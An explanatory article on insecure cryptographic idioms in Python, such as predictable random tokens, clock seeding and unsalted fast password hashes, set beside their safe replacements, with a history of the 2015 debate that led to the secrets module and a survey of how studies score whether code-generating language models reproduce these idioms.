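# Insecure cryptographic idioms in Python code, and whether language models reproduce them

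## What secret values, hashes and encryption need from code

An insecure cryptographic idiom is a short, familiar piece of code that works but lacks the security its task needs. Programmers write these idioms when they create password-reset links, store passwords, encrypt files or connect to servers. Language models that generate code learned from code containing these idioms, so researchers have begun to measure whether the models reproduce them.

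The two Python functions below each return a 32-character token of the sort a website puts in a password-reset link.

```python
import random
import secrets

def reset_token_a():
    return "".join(random.choice("0123456789abcdef") for _ in range(32))

def reset_token_b():
    return secrets.token_hex(16)
```

`reset_token_a` picks 32 hexadecimal digits one at a time. `reset_token_b` requests 16 random bytes and writes each as two hexadecimal digits, as the Python documentation's *secrets* page describes. Both would pass a test suite that checks that the result has 32 characters, all hexadecimal digits, and that a thousand calls return a thousand different tokens. Only `reset_token_b` is safe, because an outsider may be able to predict the output of the algorithm that `reset_token_a` uses to pick its digits.

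More tests of that kind would not help, because either function could have produced any given string of 32 digits. Statistical tests do no better, since the designers of ordinary generators aim for output that looks statistically random. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, shows the difference with a similar token function. Its example sets the generator's starting value to 12345, prints three tokens, sets the value to 12345 again and prints the same three. But a programmer would need to suspect the generator already to think of writing that test.

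### Random values and entropy

Python's `random` module contains a pseudo-random number generator (PRNG), an algorithm whose output looks random but is determined entirely by its internal state. A starting value called the seed sets the first state. *PEP 506* (D’Aprano, 2015), the proposal that led to the `secrets` module, points out that scientific simulations and game replays need to return a generator to a known state, but this repeatability is a flaw when generating secrets.

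A cryptographically secure PRNG (CSPRNG) is one whose next output nobody can feasibly predict from earlier outputs. Operating systems provide a CSPRNG, and `secrets.token_bytes(16)` draws 16 bytes from it.

Entropy measures, in bits, how hard a value is to guess. A value with *n* bits of entropy is one of about 2ⁿ equally likely values. One hexadecimal digit chosen uniformly has 4 bits, so 32 of them have 128 bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A random eight-character password drawn from the 62 letters and digits has 8 × log₂ 62 ≈ 47.6 bits.

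A value's entropy depends on how the program chose it, so even a long value can have little entropy. MITRE's *CWE-338*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a library for encrypted connections whose weak generator could produce only 65,536 different keys. Since 65,536 is 2¹⁶, those keys had at most 16 bits of entropy, however long they were. According to the Python documentation, 256 bits is believed, as of 2015, to be sufficient for the typical uses of `secrets`. MITRE notes that even standards documents and cryptography papers share no common definition of randomness or entropy.

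### Hashes, salts, derived keys and authentication codes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. On every computer, the SHA-256 hash of `hello` is a 64-digit hexadecimal number beginning 2cf24dba. If a cryptographic hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly recover an unknown, hard-to-guess input from its hash or find two inputs with the same hash. Functions can lose these properties as attacks improve. MITRE's *CWE-327* dates the theoretical break of the SHA-1 hash function to 2005 and the practical break, which cost $110,000, to 2017. Python's `hashlib.sha1` still runs and returns a value of the right length.

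Websites store hashes of passwords so that a thief who copies the database does not get the passwords. If two users both choose `sunflower`, plain hashing stores the same value twice, and whoever guesses one password has guessed both. A salt is a random value stored with a password hash so that equal passwords get different hashes. The salt need not be secret, and in Python `os.urandom(16)` produces a suitable one. MITRE's *CWE-798* recommends a separate random salt for each hash because it makes guessing take more computation.

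A key derivation function turns a password or another secret into a key of a chosen length. Versions for passwords are deliberately slow because people tend to choose passwords with little entropy, and making each guess take more work makes up for some of that. The call `hashlib.scrypt(password, salt=salt, n=2**14, r=8, p=1, dklen=32)` returns a 32-byte key, and `n`, `r` and `p` determine how much work and memory each guess requires.

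Anyone can compute a plain hash, so a hash attached to a message does not prove who wrote it. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. A website can compute a tag with `hmac.new(key, b"user=17", "sha256").hexdigest()` and attach it to a cookie, the small record a browser returns with each visit. A visitor who changes the cookie to `user=18` cannot produce the matching tag without the key.

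### Encryption and certificate checks

Symmetric encryption uses one key both to scramble data and to recover it. For example, a backup program that encrypts a file with AES, today's standard method, needs the same key to restore it.

Encryption needs a value that changes each time, as well as a key. Suppose a clinic encrypts the test results `positive` and `negative` under one key, and nothing else varies. Every positive result then produces the same encrypted text, and an onlooker who learns one patient's result can read all the others. An initialisation vector (IV), or nonce, prevents this. It must change with every encryption under the same key, and for some methods it must also be unpredictable. For AES in GCM mode, `os.urandom(12)` gives a nonce of the usual size. The program stores the nonce unencrypted beside the encrypted data, because decryption needs it too.

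Encryption that only hides data may still let an attacker alter it. For example, someone who cannot read an encrypted payment order may still be able to change the amount. Authenticated encryption hides the data and also detects any change to the encrypted data. AES-GCM, for instance, produces a tag, much like a MAC, which the receiving program checks before it accepts the message.

GÉANT's *Cryptography Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, a guidance page from the European research-network organisation, recommends this mode with a two-line Python example that contains a mistake. The first line sets up AES-GCM with a new nonce from `os.urandom`, and the second uses that setup to decrypt a message and check its tag. Decryption needs the nonce that was used for encryption, so the tag check fails and the program stops with an error. Any functional test would therefore expose the mistake. If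 a programmer instead wrote one constant nonce into both the encrypting and the decrypting code, every message would decrypt correctly even though the code was insecure.

Certificate checking verifies who is at the other end of an encrypted connection. A web server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties its name to its public key. The client program should check that an authority it trusts signed the certificate, that the name matches and that the certificate has not expired. With Python's popular `requests` library, `requests.get(url, verify=False)` skips these checks. The page still loads and the traffic is still encrypted, but the other end may be an impostor who reads the traffic and passes it on to the real server.

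### The CWE catalogue

Most researchers take their names for these mistakes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue run by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. Each weakness has a number that identifies it but does not rank it. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 on 28 October. This version lists 956 weaknesses and adds a view matched to OpenSSF's secure coding guide for Python. Three entries recur in work on cryptographic code.

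| Number | MITRE's name | Example in Python |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-327 | Use of a Broken or Risky Cryptographic Algorithm | encrypting with `DES.new(key, DES.MODE_ECB)` |
| CWE-338 | Use of Cryptographically Weak Pseudo-Random Number Generator (PRNG) | `random.choice` in a reset token |
| CWE-798 | Use of Hard-coded Credentials | `key = b"mySecretKey12345"` in the source file |

CWE-798 covers passwords as well as keys. MITRE's example is a Java program that logs in to a database as "scott" with the password "tiger". The program runs successfully, but it exposes the password to everyone who has the code.

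CWE-327 is broader than the other two. MITRE classes it as very abstract and asks people to look first at the narrower entries beneath it, such as CWE-328 for weak hashes. Two studies that both report CWE-327 may therefore have counted different mistakes.

### Why a language model might repeat old mistakes

A language model writes code one small piece of text at a time. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns high probability to whatever came next in a very large body of text. Given a request for a reset-token function, the model continues with code that resembles what followed similar requests and function names in that text. Much of the text came from public sources. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes one training set, The Pile, which includes 95 gigabytes from the code-hosting site GitHub and 32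 gigabytes from Stack Exchange, the family of question-and-answer forums that includes Stack Overflow. When D'Aprano searched Google in 2015 for how to generate passwords in Python, the first result was a tutorial that used `random`, and the second was a Stack Overflow question whose accepted answer also used it. If insecure examples like these outnumber safe ones in the training data, the insecure idiom may be the most probable continuation.

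This is a hypothesis, though some sources treat it as settled. GÉANT gives it, without data, as the reason for most of the cryptographic flaws on its page, which also advertises code-review services. Ji and colleagues are more careful. They cite research in which models reproduced flaws from their training data, call this part of the explanation, and leave open how reliably models copy the patterns they have seen. They also suggest that benchmarks may play a part. Developers often judge code models by benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that tests whether code works but not whether it is secure. `reset_token_a` would pass a test of that type.

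Counting idioms in model output can show whether the old mistakes resurface, but showing that old tutorials are the cause would require access to the training data, which developers seldom give. The hypothesis does not imply any particular rate of mistakes either, because public text also contains warnings against `random` and a good deal of code written since Python 3.6 introduced `secrets`.

### How researchers score generated code

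Some studies run security tests or live attacks against the generated program. Insecure cryptographic code usually produces output that looks right, so researchers mostly check for it with static analysis or an LLM judge.

Static analysis means checking source code for flaws without running it. Bandit, a free analyser for Python, parses a program into a tree and applies rules to it. Its rule B311 reports calls to standard pseudo-random generators whatever their purpose, so it can flag a dice game as well as a reset token. MITRE warns that analysers can miss flaws when they do not cover the cryptographic library in use. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) notes that CodeQL, an analyser that traces data through a program, can miss flaws that depend on a particular path, value or run-time condition. An example might be a key that is constant only because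 of a default setting elsewhere.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured how often analysers miss insecure code and how often they flag safe code, using working programs from three models. On one benchmark, Bandit and a similar tool, Semgrep, flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the programs that failed a security test. On another, whose makers had chosen tasks because analysers flag the solutions, the tools caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but 39% to 52% of the programs they flagged were safe, according to the study's LLM judge. Both benchmarks cover many kinds of weakness. Analysers are best at patterns like a call to `random` or `hashlib.md5`, which sits on one line under a well-known name, so they probably miss fewer cryptographic idioms than these figures suggest, though there is less reason to expect fewer false alarms.

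An LLM judge is a language model that scores the output of other models against fixed rules. Given the request along with the code, it can in principle distinguish the dice game from the reset token. LLM judges have typically erred by reporting too many flaws. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) manually checked the verdicts of three analysers and two LLM judges on a random sample of 44 generated programs. Their published counts cover 42 of these, 21 with a flaw and 21 without.

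| Scorer | Kind | Flaws missed (of 21) | False alarms (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | static analyser | 19 | 0 |
| Bandit | static analyser | 18 | 2 |
| Bearer | static analyser | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | LLM judge | 1 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B | LLM judge | 0 | 21 |

The Llama judge flagged every program, so its perfect detection rate is meaningless. The Qwen judge once reported that a program leaked sensitive data through its log, but the program kept no log. Both are 2024 models, and newer judges do better. Lunghi and colleagues compared a GPT-5.1 judge with two human experts on 50 programs. The judge agreed with one expert on 74% of them and with the other on 72%. The experts agreed with each other on only 66%. One called 30 programs secure, and the other called 17 secure. When the experts agreed, the judge matched them 85% of the time. Some of the error in any such score therefore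 reflects disagreement about what counts as insecure.

All this affects the vulnerability rate, the share of generated programs in which the scorer finds at least one flaw. On the same set of programs, Dai and colleagues got a rate of about 1% from CodeQL, 25% from Bandit and 35% from Bearer. Bearer's most frequent finding was CWE-327, with 200 reports. A rate can also be low because the code does nothing. In one of their cases, a technique meant to make a model's code safer left only the import lines and the function's header, where a scanner finds no flaw. A vulnerability rate therefore means little unless someone has also checked that the code works.

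## Using Python's random module for tokens, passwords and keys

Programmers who want an unpredictable string in Python often import `random` because its name seems to fit the task. The insecure idiom usually takes one of these forms.

```python
import random, string, time

random.seed(int(time.time()))                  # seed from the clock

alphabet = string.ascii_letters + string.digits
password = "".join(random.choice(alphabet) for _ in range(12))

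login_code = random.randint(100000, 999999)    # one-time code

key = random.getrandbits(256).to_bytes(32, "big")   # encryption key
```

The password has 12 characters, the code has six digits and the key has 32 bytes, as intended. Python 3.9 added `random.randbytes`, which can generate a 32-byte key in one call. The function's entry in the `random` module's documentation includes a note not to use it for security tokens.

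For years this was also the advice a beginner was most likely to find. *Python's Source of Randomness and the random.py module Redux* (Stufft, 2015), a message to a mailing list for Python's developers, quotes the top three Google results for "python random password". The first was a Stack Overflow answer that used `random.choice`, and it had stood for roughly four years before an edit added a safe version underneath.

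The next result was a question from someone who knew about the operating system's generator and had written `random.seed = (os.urandom(1024))`. Because of the equals sign, the line replaces the module's `seed` function with a block of bytes and doesn't reseed the generator. The remaining result used `random.choice` inside a loop over `range(size, 12)`, with `size` set to 8. That loop runs four times, so the function returns four-character passwords, a mistake that a simple length check would catch. There are only 62⁴ such passwords, or about 14.8 million (23.8 bits).

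### The Mersenne Twister

All these calls use a PRNG called the Mersenne Twister. According to Hiroshima University's *What is Mersenne Twister (MT)?*, Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura developed it in 1996 and 1997. It keeps 19,937 bits of state in an array of 624 32-bit numbers. The algorithm produces each output by applying fixed bit operations to a number from the array, and it periodically computes a new array from the old one by a fixed rule, adding no randomness after the seed.

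The period of a generator is the number of outputs before the sequence repeats. For the Mersenne Twister it is 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1, a number of about 6,000 digits. Its inventors also proved that the outputs are evenly spread in 623 dimensions. This means that, over a whole period, every possible run of 623 consecutive 32-bit outputs (19,936 bits) appears twice, except the run of all zeros, which appears once.

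These properties suit Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by averaging many random trials. A physicist simulating particle collisions needs random numbers that are quick to generate and evenly distributed. If a result looks odd, the physicist can use `random.seed`, `random.getstate` and `random.setstate` to repeat the run.

None of this makes the output hard to predict. A 19,937-bit counter that goes up by one each time has an equally long period, but anyone who sees one value knows the next. Hiroshima University's *Mersenne Twister Home Page* warns that the generator is basically for Monte Carlo work and is not cryptographically secure "as is", which leaves room for building something secure on top of it. In *Mersenne Twister and Fubuki Stream/Block Cipher*, Matsumoto, Nishimura and colleagues call the generator non-secure and propose a cipher that multiplies its successive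 outputs together and releases only the top eight bits of the running product.

The Mersenne Twister is unsuitable for generating secrets, and there is some dispute about whether it is still a good choice even for simulation. Python's documentation describes it as one of the most extensively tested random number generators. *It Is High Time We Let Go Of The Mersenne Twister* (2019) surveys results from the previous 20 years and concludes that the generator has severe defects and should never be used as a general-purpose PRNG. The two statements are compatible, since extensive testing is also how people find defects.

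### A guessable seed

The same seed always gives the same outputs, so the output of the Mersenne Twister is never harder to guess than its seed. The clock-seeding line at the top of this section uses the time in whole seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so someone who knows the day the program ran has 86,400 possible seeds to try. The 256-bit key made after that line therefore has at most 16.4 bits of entropy (log₂ 86,400). A 32-byte key from the operating system has 256 bits of entropy, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible values.

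Counting time in microseconds instead of seconds helps, but not enough. A day then has 86.4 billion possible values, or 36.3 bits. An attacker who also knows the minute has only 60 million values to try, or 25.8 bits.

The mistake is old and is not limited to Python. MITRE illustrates CWE-338 with a Java program and a C program that both seed from the clock, and it lists predictable seeds separately as CWE-337. A public vulnerability database lists 316 reported flaws under CWE-338. One of them, from 2014, concerns OleumTech wireless gateways and sensor modules, which generated encryption keys from only a time value.

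Python programs that never call `random.seed` avoid this failure, because the module seeds itself on import from the operating system's randomness, or from the clock if that is unavailable. Hettinger (2014) proposed in *Better seeding for the random module* that the seed be increased from 32 bytes to 2,500, enough to reach every possible state of the generator. Other developers objected that well-known encryption programs also used 32 bytes, or 256 bits. Tim Peters replied that the Mersenne Twister's proven properties hold over its whole period, so they aren't guaranteed when seeds can reach only a small subset of states. He later conceded that any one program sees only a tiny part of the period anyway, and called the change "better safe than sorry". The change was accepted, but it did little to protect tokens, because a 256-bit seed was already impossible to guess.

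Programmers who add a clock seed "for extra randomness" therefore replace a seed of about 20,000 bits with one of 16 to 36.

### State that outputs reveal

An unguessable seed does not help if outsiders can work out the generator's state later. The Mersenne Twister, unlike a CSPRNG, was not designed to prevent this. D'Aprano reports that reconstructing its internal state from outputs is not difficult, and that anyone who has the state can compute all past and future values. A website's existing tokens are therefore at risk as well as its future ones.

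Python makes this worse because functions such as `random.choice` and `random.randint` share one hidden generator across the whole running program. Suppose one file of a web application picks a random banner image and another, by a different author, creates password-reset links. If both call `random`, their values come from the same sequence, and the banner choices may give information about the links. A reviewer who reads only the banner code will find nothing wrong with it.

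Something similar happened in Plone, a content-management system built on the Zope web framework. D'Aprano quotes the developer Hanno Schlichting, who recalled that Plone printed a random number on its error pages while several security modules used the same generator for session identifiers and password-reset links, and that someone demonstrated a practical attack. Schlichting was writing from memory and could no longer find a working link to the details, but D'Aprano adds that another developer, Christian Heimes, reported the problem to Zope's security team in 2012.

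The best-documented research concerns PHP. Argyros and Kiayias (2012) showed in *I Forgot Your Password* that an attacker could take over accounts in PHP web applications by predicting password-reset tokens. Three years later, both sides of the debate over Python's random module used the paper as their main evidence.

### The 2015 debate over Python's default

Theo de Raadt, founder of the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, wrote several long emails to Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, about the language's default random number generator. Van Rossum passed the question to the developers' mailing list on 9 September 2015 in *Should our default random number generator be secure?* (van Rossum, 2015). De Raadt worried that people were using `random` for security without realising how wrong that was; he had no complaint about the seed. Van Rossum mentioned both the warning in the documentation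 and the meme that "nobody reads the docs".

Stufft wrote to de Raadt directly and set out the case the same day. Python already had the Mersenne Twister for people who need repeatable output, and `os.urandom` for people who know they need cryptographic randomness. Stufft was concerned with everyone else, such as a web developer who needs session identifiers for a cookie and has no reason to think that one kind of random number differs from another. He wanted the default to be safe for them and the unsafe generator to be available to anyone who asked for it by name. He thought that adding a warning to the documentation had hidden a badly designed interface instead of fixing it.

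Python core developer Alyssa Coghlan proposed sorting generators into "seedable", "seedless" and "system" in *Globally configurable random number generation* (Coghlan, 2015), using names that a beginner could understand without any security theory. As evidence that developers ignore warnings, she cited the web framework Django, whose documentation restricts the `runserver` command to local development. `runserver` was nevertheless one of the most popular web servers on beginner-friendly hosting services. She also noted that such mistakes often harm the application's users rather than the developer.

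Coghlan (2015) simplified her earlier proposal in *PEP 504*, a Python Enhancement Proposal under which `random.choice` and similar functions would use the operating system's random number generator by default from Python 3.6 onwards. Scientists who needed repeatable runs would call a new function, `random.ensure_repeatable()`. Old simulation code would keep working, because calling `random.seed`, `random.getstate` or `random.setstate` would switch the program back to the Mersenne Twister and issue a warning.

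Coghlan's strongest argument was that programmers who misuse `random` often get no feedback to learn from. She called the misuse a "silent security failure" because a programmer learns of it only from a reviewer or from a break-in, which may happen years later or go unnoticed. A safe default would also make every old tutorial that used `random.choice` for passwords acceptable instead of harmful for readers on the new version, without anyone having to find and correct it.

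The opponents had several objections, and some were good ones.

- **Speed.** Asking the operating system for every number is much slower than computing it inside the program. Coghlan accepted that programs with no need for security would slow down unless they opted out.
- **Compatibility.** Many people used `random` correctly and disliked having to ask for behaviour they already had. Van Rossum called the plan a "panicky over-reaction". Coghlan replied that a change proposed in 2015 for release in about 2017 was hardly panic, and that the problem was chronic and not acute.
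- **False assurance.** David Mertz, whose message Coghlan quotes, thought that telling people `random` was now safe would make overall security worse.
- **Other mistakes.** Antoine Pitrou argued that anyone who fails to notice that code is security-sensitive will go wrong elsewhere too, and suggested a library for generating secrets. Benfield (2015), replying in the thread that Stufft had started, asked whether that meant nobody should fix any of the mistakes.
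- **Lack of proven harm.** Marc-André Lemburg thought the module "secure enough" for many purposes because its default seed is unpredictable. In the exchange that Lemburg (2015) continued in van Rossum's thread, Cory Benfield answered that this could not include passwords or session cookies, since an observer of many earlier values can predict later ones.

Lemburg had a point about small cases, since a script that starts afresh, prints one password and stops gives an outsider very little to observe. But the same three lines, pasted into a web server that runs for months, give every visitor values to observe, and tutorial writers can't control where readers paste the code.

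Peters remarked that nobody had produced one example of harm in the many languages with non-cryptographic generators. Smith (2015) replied in van Rossum's thread with a link to Argyros and Kiayias's work on PHP. This did not settle the matter, because many developers believed that PHP seeded its Mersenne Twister badly and was an easier target than Python. Peters (2015) then wrote, in the mailing-list thread on *PEP 504*, that Argyros and Kiayias's paper would have had almost nothing of practical interest to report if PHP had offered a built-in function for secure tokens.

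That was the idea behind PEP 506, which D'Aprano submitted on 19 September, four days after Coghlan's proposal. He agreed with her that programmers miss the documentation's warning, explaining that some never read the page, some read it without realising that their own use involves security, and others copy code from websites that give poor advice. When a Stack Overflow user warned that the popular answer was unsafe, someone replied, "I think you worry too much."

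D'Aprano proposed leaving `random` alone and adding a module with functions for the tasks people ask about, such as making a password-reset token. People could also copy its code as an example. Van Rossum liked the general approach. In a message that Coghlan quotes, he observed that a new module makes the fix a simple change of import, and that there would be years before the release to fill Stack Overflow with better advice. Coghlan withdrew PEP 504 because he thought a standard module would make the right way the easy way without breaking anything. The new module, `secrets`, shipped with Python 3.6.

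The decision did not protect people who never learn that `secrets` exists. In the PEP 504 thread, Turnbull (2015) pointed out that most password recipes on Stack Overflow either began with `random` or silently fell back to it when the system generator was missing. Those recipes remain insecure in every version of Python, and so does any code that a person or a language model copies from them. Under PEP 504, most would have become safe in 2016. The exceptions would have been in programs that called `random.seed`, perhaps in an imported library, because a single call would have switched all password generation back to the Mersenne Twister. For that reason, Coghlan's draft advised developers of security libraries to keep using the system generator.

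Go later made the change that Python had declined. *Secure Randomness in Go 1.22* (Cox and Valsorda, 2024) describes how that release put a cryptographic source behind the ordinary `math/rand` package, so that accidentally using it for secrets does far less damage. In the design discussion, Go's developers found that the new source, ChaCha8, ran at about the same speed as the one it replaced, partly because they could remove a lock that had made threads wait for each other. ChaCha8 belongs to the same family of algorithms that de Raadt had recommended for Python. The performance objection of 2015 applied to asking the operating system for each number, and a fast CSPRNG inside the program would probably have met it, but the compatibility objection is harder to answer.

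### Safe replacements in Python

Rewriting the opening example takes about as much typing as the original.

```python
import secrets, string

alphabet = string.ascii_letters + string.digits
password = "".join(secrets.choice(alphabet) for _ in range(12))

login_code = f"{secrets.randbelow(10**6):06d}"

key = secrets.token_bytes(32)
```

The clock seed has gone, and nothing takes its place. The functions in `secrets` have no seed to set.

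| Call | Result | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| `secrets.token_bytes(32)` | 32 bytes | 256 |
| `os.urandom(32)` | 32 bytes | 256 |
| `secrets.token_hex(16)` | 32 hexadecimal digits | 128 |
| `secrets.token_urlsafe(32)` | 43 characters that are safe in a web address | 256 |
| `secrets.choice(alphabet)`, 12 times | 12 letters and digits | 71.5 |
| `secrets.randbelow(10**6)` | a whole number from 0 to 999,999 | 19.9 |
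| `uuid.uuid4()` | an identifier of 36 characters, with hyphens | 122 |

The argument to a `token_` function is the number of random bytes, and the length of the resulting text depends on the encoding. `token_urlsafe` uses Base64, which packs six bits into each character, so 32 bytes take 43 characters and 16 bytes take 22. Without an argument, the functions use a default, which PEP 506 set at 32 bytes. According to the Python documentation, that default may change even in a maintenance release, so a programmer who stores tokens in a fixed-width database column should pass the number explicitly.

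`secrets.choice` works on any sequence, including a list of words. The documentation has a recipe that joins four words from a dictionary file into a passphrase. With a list of 7,776 words, that gives 4 × log₂ 7,776 ≈ 51.7 bits of entropy. Another recipe generates ten-character passwords from letters and digits until one has a lowercase letter, an uppercase letter and at least three digits. Such rules make a random password slightly easier to guess because they shrink the set of possible passwords. This loop rejects about four candidates in five, which lowers the entropy from 59.5 bits to 57.3.

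A six-digit login code has under 20 bits of entropy however carefully a program picks it, so its safety depends on a short lifetime and a limit on attempts. With five attempts, a guesser has a 1 in 200,000 chance of success. The insecure version with `random.randint(100000, 999999)` also excludes a tenth of the possible codes, because none can begin with zero. The `:06d` in the safe version keeps leading zeros that Python would otherwise drop.

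`os.urandom` returns raw bytes from the operating system, and `secrets` is a thin layer over it. Raw bytes are right for keys, salts and nonces, but converting them to letters by hand tends to introduce small errors. For instance, a program might choose from 62 characters using each byte's remainder after division by 62. A byte has 256 values, and 256 = 4 × 62 + 8, so each of the first eight characters comes up five times for every four appearances of each of the others. `secrets.choice` avoids this imbalance.

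For operations that `secrets` lacks, such as shuffling, programmers can use `SystemRandom`, a class that has the methods of `random` but gets its randomness from the operating system. An online card room, for example, could call `secrets.SystemRandom().shuffle(deck)`. The `seed` method of `SystemRandom` silently does nothing, so a programmer who seeds it to make a test repeatable will get different results on each run. Calling `getstate`, however, raises an error.

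All of these depend on the operating system, as OpenSSF notes. A computer that has just started may not have gathered enough unpredictable events yet, and the wait can last up to several minutes, according to *PEP 524*, another Python proposal. Since Python 3.6, `os.urandom` on Linux waits until the system generator is ready instead of returning weak bytes.

`uuid4` creates a universally unique identifier (UUID), a 128-bit label that programs use to name records without coordinating. Six bits are fixed, and the other 122 are random bits that Python takes from the operating system. Other kinds of UUID are unsuitable for secrets. `uuid1`, for example, combines the time with an identifier for the machine. OWASP's *Random Values*, part of a checklist for web applications from a non-profit security organisation, requires UUIDs to be version 4 and to come from a CSPRNG, because others may be predictable.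 When code moves to another language, the library there may fill a version 4 UUID from an ordinary PRNG, and the result will look the same. For a reset link, `token_urlsafe` makes the intention clearer.

### Where random is still the right tool

`random` suits any task in which nobody gains by guessing the next value. Coghlan lists computer games, map generation and shuffling the order of software tests. If a test suite fails only in one particular order, the developer can reproduce that order from a stored seed. Statisticians use the module to resample data, and teachers use it for number-guessing games. `secrets` would be slower for all of these, and developers could not use a seed to repeat a run.

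Python's developers guarantee that `random.random()` will give the same sequence for the same seed in future versions, provided the program uses a compatible seeding method. They make no such promise for most other functions, so a seeded `random.shuffle` may produce a different order after an upgrade. The generator's period also limits shuffling. A list of 2,080 items is the longest whose possible orders number fewer than the period, 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1. Most orders of a longer list can never occur, though this hardly matters when shuffling a playlist.

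Games and draws with prizes are harder to judge, because whether `random.choice(names)` is safe depends on what is at stake. It is fine for choosing who makes the tea, but a raffle organiser should use `SystemRandom`, because an entrant who could predict the draw would profit from it.

### Counterparts in other languages

Other languages have the same problem, and the unsafe function usually has the shorter, more obvious name. In JavaScript, programmers use `Math.random`. In 2015, after what he called a rather cursory search, D'Aprano found no well-known standard function for strong random values in the core language, although most browsers had begun to offer `crypto.getRandomValues` and the server platform Node.js had `crypto.randomBytes`.

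Java's `java.util.Random` has only 48 bits of state, so a key generated from it can have at most 48 bits of entropy. Google's Android Developers site recommends `SecureRandom` and lists past flaws from weak generators in the web system Drupal and the anonymity network Tor. Its Kotlin example of the unsafe version could mislead a reader who skims, because the comment reads "Create instance of SecureRandom class" but the line below creates a plain `Random`.

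The C counterpart of Python's `random` module is `rand`, which programmers often seed with the current time by calling `srand(time(NULL))`. For secure random values in C, Paragon Initiative Enterprises (2016), a security company, calls `randombytes_buf` from the free library libsodium the easiest and safest choice. Some systems also provide `getentropy` or `arc4random_buf`.

Three PHP functions, `mt_rand`, `rand` and `uniqid`, are unsafe for generating security values. Sourcery's *Insecure Random Number Generation for Cryptographic Use*, a page from a company that sells code-review software, shows a key built from `mt_rand` and a nonce built from `rand`, and replaces both with `random_bytes`. By default, `uniqid` returns 13 characters derived from the current time in microseconds, so someone who knows the second in which a program called it has only a million values to try. The PHP manual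 warns against using it for security, but D’Aprano believed, without a source to hand, that several mature PHP applications did so anyway.

Go's 2024 change protects only programs that use the top-level functions of `math/rand` without setting a seed. A generator created from a fixed seed is as predictable as before, and `crypto/rand` remains the right package for secrets.

| Language | Unsafe for secrets | Safe replacement |
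|---|---|---|
| Python | `random.choice`, `random.randint`, `random.getrandbits` | `secrets.choice`, `secrets.randbelow`, `secrets.token_bytes` |
| JavaScript | `Math.random()` | `crypto.getRandomValues()` in browsers, `crypto.randomBytes()` in Node.js |
| Java | `java.util.Random`, `Math.random()` | `java.security.SecureRandom` |
| C | `rand()` after `srand(time(NULL))` | `randombytes_buf()` from libsodium, or `getentropy()` and `arc4random_buf()` where available |
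| PHP | `rand()`, `mt_rand()`, `uniqid()` | `random_bytes()`, `random_int()` |
| Go | `math/rand`, above all before version 1.22 or with a fixed seed | `crypto/rand` |

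## Storing passwords with fast hashes and comparing secrets with ==

A website can create all its tokens with `secrets` and still store its users' passwords badly, usually with one of these two assignments.

```python
import hashlib

stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
stored = hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
```

Either hash function gives a working login system, because only the right password reproduces the stored value. But someone who copies the database can guess passwords without a login page limiting the number of attempts. The code adds no salt and both hash functions are fast, and each fault reduces the computation needed for guessing.

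### No salt

Without a salt, the password `sunflower` has the same SHA-256 hash on every website that stores passwords this way. MITRE's *MID-049*, a page on secure password storage, notes that attackers have used precomputed tables of hashes to speed up guessing. Even without a table, an attacker can test a guess against every account in the database with one hash calculation.

Some programmers use the username as a salt. Two users of one site who share a password then get different hashes, but an account called `admin` has the same salt on every site that does this. A constant salt in the source code defeats public tables of precomputed hashes, but users with the same password still get the same hash. A random salt for each account avoids both problems.

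Advice on salt length varies. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's rules on digital identity, sets a minimum of 32 bits. With random 32-bit salts, the first repeat comes on average after about 82,000 accounts. A repeat does little harm because it affects only the accounts that share the salt, but a longer salt adds almost no overhead. Python's *hashlib* documentation recommends about 16 bytes (128 bits) or more.

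### A hash built for speed

SHA-256's speed is useful for checking a large download but is a weakness when storing passwords. *Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, forbids servers from storing passwords with functions that are "cryptographically secure but designed for speed", and gives SHA-256 as the example.

A key derivation function such as PBKDF2 slows password guessing by repeating a hash many times. With 600,000 repetitions, each guess takes about 1.2 million times as much computation as with a single hash, because each PBKDF2 repetition runs the hash function twice. The website does this extra work once per login, but an attacker has to do it for every guess.

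How fast attackers can guess passwords depends on their hardware. *The Complete Guide to Password Hashing* (Gupta, 2026) reports that a modern graphics card can compute about 180 billion hashes per second, but it gives the same figure for MD5 and SHA-256 and cites no source for either. Suppose, more cautiously, that an attacker can compute 10 billion SHA-256 hashes per second and wants to try ten million common passwords against a million stolen accounts.

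| Storage | No salt | Random salt for each account |
|---|---|---|
| One SHA-256 hash | 0.001 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 600,000 repetitions | 10 minutes | 19 years |

Passwords need both protections, but even together they do little for a targeted user whose password is on the list, because an attacker can try the whole list against one account in ten minutes. Repeating the hash 600,000 times adds the equivalent of log₂ 600,000 ≈ 19.2 bits of entropy, which matters more when the password is already reasonably good. Trying every possible eight-character password of letters and digits would take about six hours with one SHA-256 hash per guess and about 415 years with 600,000.

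### Replacing MD5 with SHA-256

Static analysers commonly flag `hashlib.md5`. Switching to `sha256`, the obvious response, removes the warning but leaves the passwords unsalted, and each guess still takes little computation.

The warning exists because MD5 and SHA-1 have known collision weaknesses, meaning that people can construct two inputs with the same hash. Collisions don't help someone guess a password, because the guesser needs an input that matches a hash already in the database. Switching to SHA-256 therefore fixes a weakness that hardly matters for stored passwords and leaves two that do, a missing salt (CWE-759 in MITRE's catalogue) and too little computational effort (CWE-916). A study that counts only weak algorithms would report no problem in the SHA-256 version.

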